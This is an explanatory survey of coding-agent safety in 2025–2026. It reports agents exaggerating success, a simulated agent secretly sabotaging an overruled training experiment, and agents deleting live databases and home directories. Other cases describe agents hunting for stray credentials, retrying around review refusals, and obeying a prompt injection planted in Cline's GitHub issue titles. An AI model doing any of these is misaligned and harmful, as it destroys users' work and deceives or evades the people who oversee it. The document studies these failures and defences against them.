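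- In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across four agents, including a Codex message that opened by saying two functions were implemented when no hidden test passed.
- *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents modify other agents. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a modified agent delivered something, it reported outcomes that its own records contradicted.

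False reports therefore persist, but how often they occur depends heavily on the task.

### Why teams of agents check less

Agents increasingly share work. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent gave at least one task to another agent. Transluce describes a coordinating agent that, after its helper failed, broke its instructions by doing the work itself and marked the job as a success.

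In November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested whether teams of agents are less careful than single agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

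With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of the team on a different task, are therefore poor guides to how a team will behave.

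Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder looked after its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors. In the news experiment, the behaviors consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

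Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager, which raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The requirements seem to have worked by making each coder more cautious, since they didn't lead to more testing.

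The study used only Claude models and treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. The teams' programs missed more patients but also saved money. Even so, the remedy takes little effort to try, and it addresses a weakness that a developer could easily overlook when every agent has done its own part correctly.

### Real logs and simulated workplaces

The judge experiments were part of a larger set of simulations Anthropic published in summer 2026. In most of them, the researchers invented a workplace and had another AI system play the people in it. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to a training experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success, though the training had run without its intended effect. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11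 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

Researchers could hardly get this comparison from logs, because few users put an agent in such a position and nobody repeats the same situation 20 times with each model. In simulations, researchers can also change one sentence and see whether the behavior changes, as they did with the judges.

The 19 out of 20 figure is almost no evidence of how often Gemini sabotages real work, because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently when it thinks so. Logs of real work largely avoid both problems, so they are a better guide to common failures.

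Logs of real coding sessions are much weaker evidence about rare problems than about common ones. If researchers found no case of sabotage in 5,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 1,700. At that rate, a company whose agents ran a million sessions a month would have around 600 cases a month.

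## Deleted databases and files, and the safeguards against them

Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in the logs of 20,574 sessions. That is too few to show how such damage usually happens, but several developers and companies have published detailed accounts of destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data and are hard or impossible to undo.

### The PocketOS deletion

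On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent's harness was Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. Cursor, Anthropic and Railway are separate companies, but some press reports confuse the companies involved. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor. The first-hand accounts are by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

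The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

To do that, it needed access to Railway's API, through which programs send commands to the service. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave control over everything else in the Railway account.

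The agent sent one delete command, and the database was gone within nine seconds. The volume belonged to the live system, not to staging. Railway's website would have given a person 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately.

Crane then learned that Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

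Railway recovered all the data, two days later according to Mallett. It also keeps off-site disaster backups, and Abdelwahab explains that the API deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so articles based only on it overstate the lasting loss.

The two sides still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway offers narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right, since the narrower tokens exist but none is limited to one kind of action. A token for managing the live site's domains would probably have needed access to the live system anyway.

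When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them. The rule the agent admitted breaking banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database clearly goes against the purpose of that rule, though the agent didn't use a git command to do it.

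### Other deletions

The best-known earlier case is from July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software, and had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway and told him that he couldn't restore it, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

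An Amazon cloud service was interrupted in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays the Financial Times's claim that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper cited four employees, according to The Stack. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had since required peer review for access to live systems.

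Several other cases involved a user's home directory, the folder that holds most of a person's files. In *Bad news*, Sebastien Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable in August for a way to clear out temporary files left by agents. Fable started a review he hadn't requested, which triggered a safety classifier that switched the session to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a script that was supposed to delete only temporary files. To prove that the script was safe, Opus 4.8 ran it with Guillemot's home directory as the target, and the script deleted the directory.

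Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of 700 GB, including a week's work, and suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed. Nobody can tell whether Fable would have been more careful. Many of the files were also on GitHub, and Guillemot used Codex to rebuild others from fragments on the disk.

The same month, a Reddit user asked Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had saved the backup in the wrong place, then deleted the user's whole profile folder, mistaking it for the misplaced copy. In September, another Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands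 on your machine'*.

OpenAI's agents have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, users said GPT-5.6 Sol had cleared a database and deleted almost every file on an investor's Mac (eWeek, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most often, the model had tried to use a temporary folder as the home directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

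| Case | The model's error | Access it had | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changed a database during a freeze | The live database | Separate development database |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Disputed | An engineer's role with more permissions than expected | Peer review of access to live systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Used a token meant for other work and mistook a live volume for a staging one | The whole Railway account | Narrower token, delay on API deletions |
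| GPT-5.6 in Codex, July 2026 | Confused a temporary folder with the home directory | The user's whole computer | Sandbox and automatic review, both switched off |
| Guillemot, August 2026 | Tested an unproven delete script on real files | The home directory | Disposable test folder |
| Opus 5 backup, August 2026 | Mistook the profile folder for a misplaced backup | The profile folder | Sandbox, or a check before deletion |
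| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Deleted files that the developer needed | A live project | Separate working copy |

### User error, product design or model behavior

Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and blames Railway even more for its tokens, backups and instant deletion. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, also faults Railway's tokens, but criticizes PocketOS for keeping such a powerful one in its code. Railway has accepted part of the blame by changing its API.

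Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool, or without one. A narrower role would have limited the damage, but the model's behavior also affects how often an agent does damage, so the user's settings aren't the only cause. An engineer with too many permissions may never use the extra ones, whereas a stuck agent may try anything its access allows. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's API, which was designed on the assumption that whoever sent a command knew why. An agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user meant.

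Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates two kinds of model failure. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The home-directory deletions look mostly like honest mistakes. The PocketOS agent was overeager when it used the token and made an honest mistake when it chose the volume. Better labels on live volumes might have prevented the mistake, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent from using the token.

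Anthropic had already described overeager behavior in the system card for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Its staff had seen agents delete remote branches after misreading an instruction, and attempt changes to a live database. The risk was therefore known, even if Crane had no reason to expect such behavior in a routine task.

### Why the cases can't show how common deletions are

Nobody knows how many agent sessions took place for each of these incidents. The press reports deleted databases but not uneventful sessions, and some companies surely keep their accidents quiet. A widely used product will also produce more stories than a less used one with the same failure rate. Claude's frequent appearance in the August and September reports therefore doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its rivals.

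Some of the reports are also hard to check. The account of the 48,218 files comes from a single Reddit post that its author later deleted, and the Opus 5 case comes from a single post. Developers can blame the wrong program. One publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing uncommitted work, then found that one of their own tools was doing it.

The logs are a better guide to the rate because they include uneventful sessions. But with only 11 episodes, the true rate could be from about one in 1,000 sessions to one in 3,700, and that range doesn't account for any errors by the AI judge.

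The public cases are more useful for showing how deletions happen. Willison (2025) quotes a December 2025 command in which Claude Code listed three project folders for deletion and accidentally added the home directory at the end. Agents running newer models were still confusing folders in this way in August 2026.

### Permission prompts and habitual approval

The oldest safeguard is to ask the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

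Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Real developers may be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own data at risk. But many don't see the prompts at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it run one that deletes files.

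### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For the discount bug, it could limit the agent to the project folder and a test database. A mistaken delete command could then ruin the project folder, but not the rest of the computer.

Real tasks often need exceptions to a sandbox's restrictions. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. Some users give up and turn the sandbox off. Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 deleted files most often when the user had enabled full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. A sandbox would have protected PocketOS only if it had blocked the agent's access to the token or to Railway's API. The agent may well have needed that API to work on a staging system hosted by Railway.

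Narrow credentials would limit the damage even when the agent can reach the service. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent fixing the discount code would get a password for the test database but not for the live one.

Least privilege fails if an agent can reach a more powerful credential than the one it was given, because agents sometimes search for one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal job that couldn't read its cloud files. The user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep the work running, but it searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. Least privilege therefore has to cover every credential on the machine, including those nobody meant to give the agent.

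Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a browser login instead, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and stores nothing on the disk. This route gives agents a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass this route with an old token from a forgotten file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

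### Backups the agent can't reach

Backups help whatever the cause of a deletion, so nobody has to predict the agent's mistake, but they must be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. In April, the agent's credentials worked on Railway's ordinary volume backups but not on its off-site copies. Even with those copies, Crane couldn't say whether the data was recoverable, and for more than a day Railway couldn't either.

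Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API for volumes and their backups. The delay protects against quick mistakes only if someone notices in time, so a deletion on a Friday evening could become permanent before Monday.

A backup also doesn't prevent the interruption. PocketOS's customers had a weekend of manual work even though all the data was recovered. And users can't rely on the agent to tell them what is recoverable, as Lemkin found with Replit.

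### Approval by a second model

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without review. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands, to a second model, the classifier. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

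The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the comments so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. Anthropic designed auto mode to block behaviors such as searching configuration files for other tokens, which the PocketOS agent apparently did.

Anthropic first tested the system on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff. It later ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen.

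| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed, per 1,000 | Harmless actions blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 52 real actions | 66 | 85 |
| Both stages | 52 real actions | 170 | 4 |
| Both stages | 1,053 planted commands | 110 | not reported |
| Human testers | 1,053 planted commands | 864 | not reported |

The 17% miss rate, the share of risky actions that would go ahead, is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The lower rate on the planted commands may reflect improvements to the classifier, or just that those commands were obviously dangerous. The 52 real actions are probably closer to the cases that matter most, in which the agent is trying to help and the danger is less obvious.

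Suppose those 1,000 risky actions were spread among a million. Auto mode would stop 830 of them and also block about 4,000 harmless actions, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. These do little harm, because Claude usually finds another way, and the harness asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Using the first stage alone would reduce the misses from 170 to 66 but block about 85,000 harmless actions, and Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

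In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change that did more good than harm.

Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little in the 1,053-person study. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, and 110 got past both. This comparison favors auto mode partly because the testers were inattentive. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

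Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

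Blocking an action helps only if the agent doesn't find a way around the block. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what models do after Auto-review refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

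### How system cards test for destructive actions

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave models difficult tasks in workspaces where it had planted changes and data belonging to the user. One score measures whether the model avoids overwriting them, and the other measures whether it also completes the task correctly.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
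| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI made the conflicts deliberately hard, so the 17% figure doesn't mean that Sol overwrites users' work that often in ordinary tasks. Sol, the new flagship, was still slightly worse than its predecessor at avoiding damage. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions as a safeguard, but replaced them with training for GPT-5.6 so that the model could work more independently.

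The written findings were a better warning than the scores. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and cleaned those up instead, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI published this on July 9. A week later, Sottiaux explained why the model had deleted users' home directories.

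The September card for GPT-6 Astra includes a different test, set in workplace software such as email and project management. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. With the policy, which users get by default, both scored 0.0%. Sol's result came two months after the reports of deleted home directories, so a score of zero on this test is poor evidence that a model is safe with full access to someone's computer.

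OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks and had each model produce a new final turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one of these turns, Astra edited a deployment script to let unreviewed code bypass a safeguard that allowed only the main version of a project to go live. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that the task might be a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behavior that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

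Anthropic's system cards describe the same weakness. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, which also covers Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognizes these actions as transgressive while taking them, so clearer rules alone may not stop them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, found no new concerning alignment properties. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported the deleted profile folder, an accident that a misread path caused without any bad intent.

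## Hidden instructions in code repositories and security flaws in AI-written code

The deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere happened without an attacker, but an outsider can also cause damage deliberately by writing text that an agent will read and obey. This is called prompt injection. In early 2026, it endangered the publishing credentials of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations.

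### The Cline case

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated assistant to sort new issues on GitHub. Whenever someone opened an issue, the assistant inserted the issue's title into a prompt for Claude, which could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write a title that tricked Claude into running commands of their choice.

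The assistant could read the code but not change it, and it could write in the issue tracker. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could tamper with those files, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal its publishing tokens. Those tokens could also be used to publish the versions that ordinary users install.

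The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that he got no real reply to further emails and a message to Cline's chief executive. He published the flaw on February 9, and Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. On February 17, someone used the still-active npm token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool.

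That version also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent, on the user's computer. Developers downloaded the version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate software, that nobody's data was stolen and that its code editor extensions were unaffected. The harm was small only because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw. The intruder could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

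Khan had tested the injection only on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions every time. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, and thinks the issue assistant was the most obvious way in. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, another bug hunter found Khan's test before its publication and used it against Cline. Prompt injection is therefore probably how the intruder got the token for the unauthorized release, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

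Cline has since stopped its publishing jobs from reusing stored files and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a login tied to each publishing run. These fixes limit what an attacker can reach after tricking Claude, which is more dependable protection than making Claude harder to trick, something they don't attempt.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

Databases have a similar problem with a known solution. If the online shop's code inserts a customer's text directly into a database command, the customer can type a command instead of a discount code, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

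Language models have no such separation, because the harness sends them the user's request and everything the agent has read as one long text. The harness can label the parts that come from outsiders, and training can make the model less likely to obey instructions in them. But the model may still obey some, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that works.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because many are legitimate. Documentation explains how to build the project, and bug reports list the steps that reproduce a bug. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and attackers disguise malicious ones as routine steps.

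The damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent with no access to secrets or the network could spoil its own work but not much else. Cline's assistant ran next to a job with publishing rights, so an issue title could endanger the computers of everyone who installed the next version.

### Separating caution from inability

An agent may seem safe only because it is incompetent. For example, an agent that fails at the first step of an installation never reaches a trap in the last step. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin. In one pair, the agent has to merge a change, and a required check is failing in the risky version but passing in the harmless one.

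Each agent attempts both versions four times. A risky task counts toward an agent's score only if the agent completes the twin every time, and the agent fails the risky task if it causes harm in any attempt. Programs check for the harm itself, such as a fake password arriving at a test server. In some tasks the user asks for something dangerous, and in others the danger is in files, search results or command output.

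| Model and harness | Twins completed | Risky tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max in Pi | 95.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Codex | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |

Equally capable agents can differ widely in safety. GLM-5.3 completed the same share of twins in Codex as in another harness, but it caused harm on far more tasks in Codex. Feng and colleagues point out that Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. This can't be the whole explanation, since Codex made much less difference to other models.

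In one case, though, the harness's instructions clearly affected the outcome. A user asked Kimi K3, running in Codex, to make internal support files downloadable without a login. The model recognized that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that it couldn't stop to ask because its instructions from the harness were to work autonomously, and it published the change. In another run, it decided that the same instruction didn't justify bypassing safety, and it stopped.

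Spotting a threat isn't always enough either. One agent suspected a program that came with the project and tested it on copies of the files, in a folder it called a "sandbox". The folder didn't restrict where the program could write, and the program put ten junk files into the real project.

Ten of the 11 models did worse when the danger came from the surrounding material than when it came from the user. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 no longer shows this gap. On tasks that both models could do, its rate of harm from surrounding material was 40 points lower than Opus 4.6's.

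The rates of harm in the table are higher than users should expect in practice. Each task was attempted four times and counted as failed if any attempt caused harm, so the 20.9% for Opus 4.8 corresponds to harm in between about 5% and 21% of single attempts. Feng and colleagues also turned off permission checks and revised tasks until a small model usually failed them. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has an interest in the ranking, though the tasks and code are public.

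### What the harness's protections achieve

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harness instead of the model. It runs one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses on 23 coding tasks with hidden attacks, switching one protection on or off at a time. Separate checks measure how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's aims it carried out. The table shows how many percentage points each measure changes when a protection is on.

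| Protection | Attacker's aims achieved | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | −66.4 | −18.3 |
| No or limited network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Limits on which files it can use | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| List of forbidden commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Treating the project as untrusted | −35.0 | −20.0 |
| Limits on outside tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
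| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

Protections interfere with legitimate work when the task and the attack need the same thing. When agents had no network access, almost all the work they could no longer do was steps that required it. Forbidding certain commands even improved the results, partly because agents stopped copying secret keys into their reports.

The attacks achieved 95.6% of their aims without any review of permission requests, and 29.2% when another language model reviewed the requests. The lower figure doesn't measure how well permission prompts work with people. People would probably stop far fewer attacks, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a planted dangerous command through. Each protection was also tested on its own set of two to four tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the protections.

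Zhu, Huang and colleagues also surveyed 40 harnesses. Of the 205 security settings they could confirm, 109 (53%) were off by default, though 26 of those were automatic approval settings, which are safer off. They could confirm a filter for injected instructions in only four harnesses, but they often had too little information about closed products to tell.

A more selective defense checks the instruction files that many projects contain, such as AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a task with all the access that such a file requests, then again with one permission removed. If the code passes its tests both times, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file. For example, renaming a function doesn't require uploading an archive to an outside server, so a file that requests the upload would be flagged. Aletheia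 caught all 314 malicious files in its test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file. It would probably miss an attack that uses only access the task needs.

### How the user's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues studied whether a developer's ordinary choices affect how vulnerable an agent is. They hid code that steals a secret in the setup or test files of 20 real projects. The attack succeeds as soon as the agent runs the code, so unlike prompt injection, it doesn't rely on text to manipulate the agent. They varied the task, the wording and the standing instructions over 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4.

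The attack's success rate depended most on the task. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. (The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates, but these figures give 5.3-fold.) Agents that read the malicious file were also much less likely to warn the user when running tests than during setup. They seemed to treat test files as files to run rather than check, unlike setup files.

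The wording of requests had a much smaller effect. Very short requests lowered attack success from 24.2% to 19.4%, while requests full of typing errors raised it to 26.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of short requests is only just statistically significant. The researchers had also chosen their three styles from 15 because those three stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which makes a chance finding more likely.

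The paper also gives two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. The first is that the agent explores more and discovers the malicious files, and the second is that it does less and never reaches them. The paper's detailed example, in which the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before the malicious test, supports the second. If so, short requests may be safer only because the agent does less of the job.

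Adding security rules made agents warn users more often but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Anyone having an agent test an unfamiliar project should therefore rely on a sandbox with no secrets in it.

### Injection results in system cards

Developers now report prompt injection tests in their system cards, and the results for coding are improving. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June card, reports that attackers who adapted their methods to the model succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.41% of coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding agents mostly face attacks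 that come through tools and outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported few failures for GPT-5.6 when attacks arrived directly in the chat but more when they came through these routes.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, as anyone could at Cline by opening more issues. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones, but repetition clearly helps the attacker. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. The same model resisted all 200 attempts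 in a restricted coding environment, so a success rate measured in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Opus 4.8's 2.09% also looks much better than its 20.9% on V3AST-Bench, but the two tests measure different things. V3AST-Bench includes dangerous requests from users and hazards with no injected instruction, such as an outdated software package that works but is unsafe. Feng and colleagues found that choosing safe packages was the hardest category for current models.

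### Code that works but isn't secure

An agent can also introduce a security flaw without an attacker prompting it. If it fixed the discount bug by pasting the customer's text into a database command, every valid discount code would work and the tests would pass. But a customer who typed a database command instead could read other people's orders.

Security benchmarks therefore check both whether each solution works and whether it is secure. SecRepoBench has 318 tasks from 27 real C and C++ projects, and the agent has to fill in a missing piece of code in each. The project's own tests check whether the solution works. A separate security test feeds the program an input that is known to have crashed a vulnerable version, and the solution counts as secure only if the program handles that input safely. The security test catches only the flaw the task is about, so a solution that passes may contain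 others.

Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code could repair vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. The model scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security, so at most about a third of its working solutions were also secure. Endor Labs sells protection against such flaws, which gives it a reason to emphasize them. The test also concerns known weak spots, so the results don't show how often Fable 5's code is unsafe in general.

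An attacker might try to widen this gap. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted instruction files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. They tested a mild and a forceful version on 36 SecRepoBench tasks, using Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and another harness, OpenCode, with two open models. Aletheia would probably miss such a file, because writing insecure code requires no extra permission.

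The files had no consistent effect. The change in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The experiment produced 204 pairs of solutions, each with one written with the file and one without it. In 30 pairs, only one solution was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the file. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and a difference of fewer than six tasks could be chance, so a real effect of as much as 15 points could have gone undetected.

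The agents' statements about the files are a clearer warning. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other two models rarely did, even when their reasoning described it as an attack. In one session, DeepSeek's model identified the file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to disregard it, but still wrote an insecure solution. Its solution without the file had been secure. That difference could also be chance, but a reviewer can't treat an agent's suspicion of a file as proof that it avoided writing insecure code.

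### Agents that repair flaws and prove code safe

The same abilities let agents find and repair flaws, including old ones that people have missed. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after finding and fixing bugs in them. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

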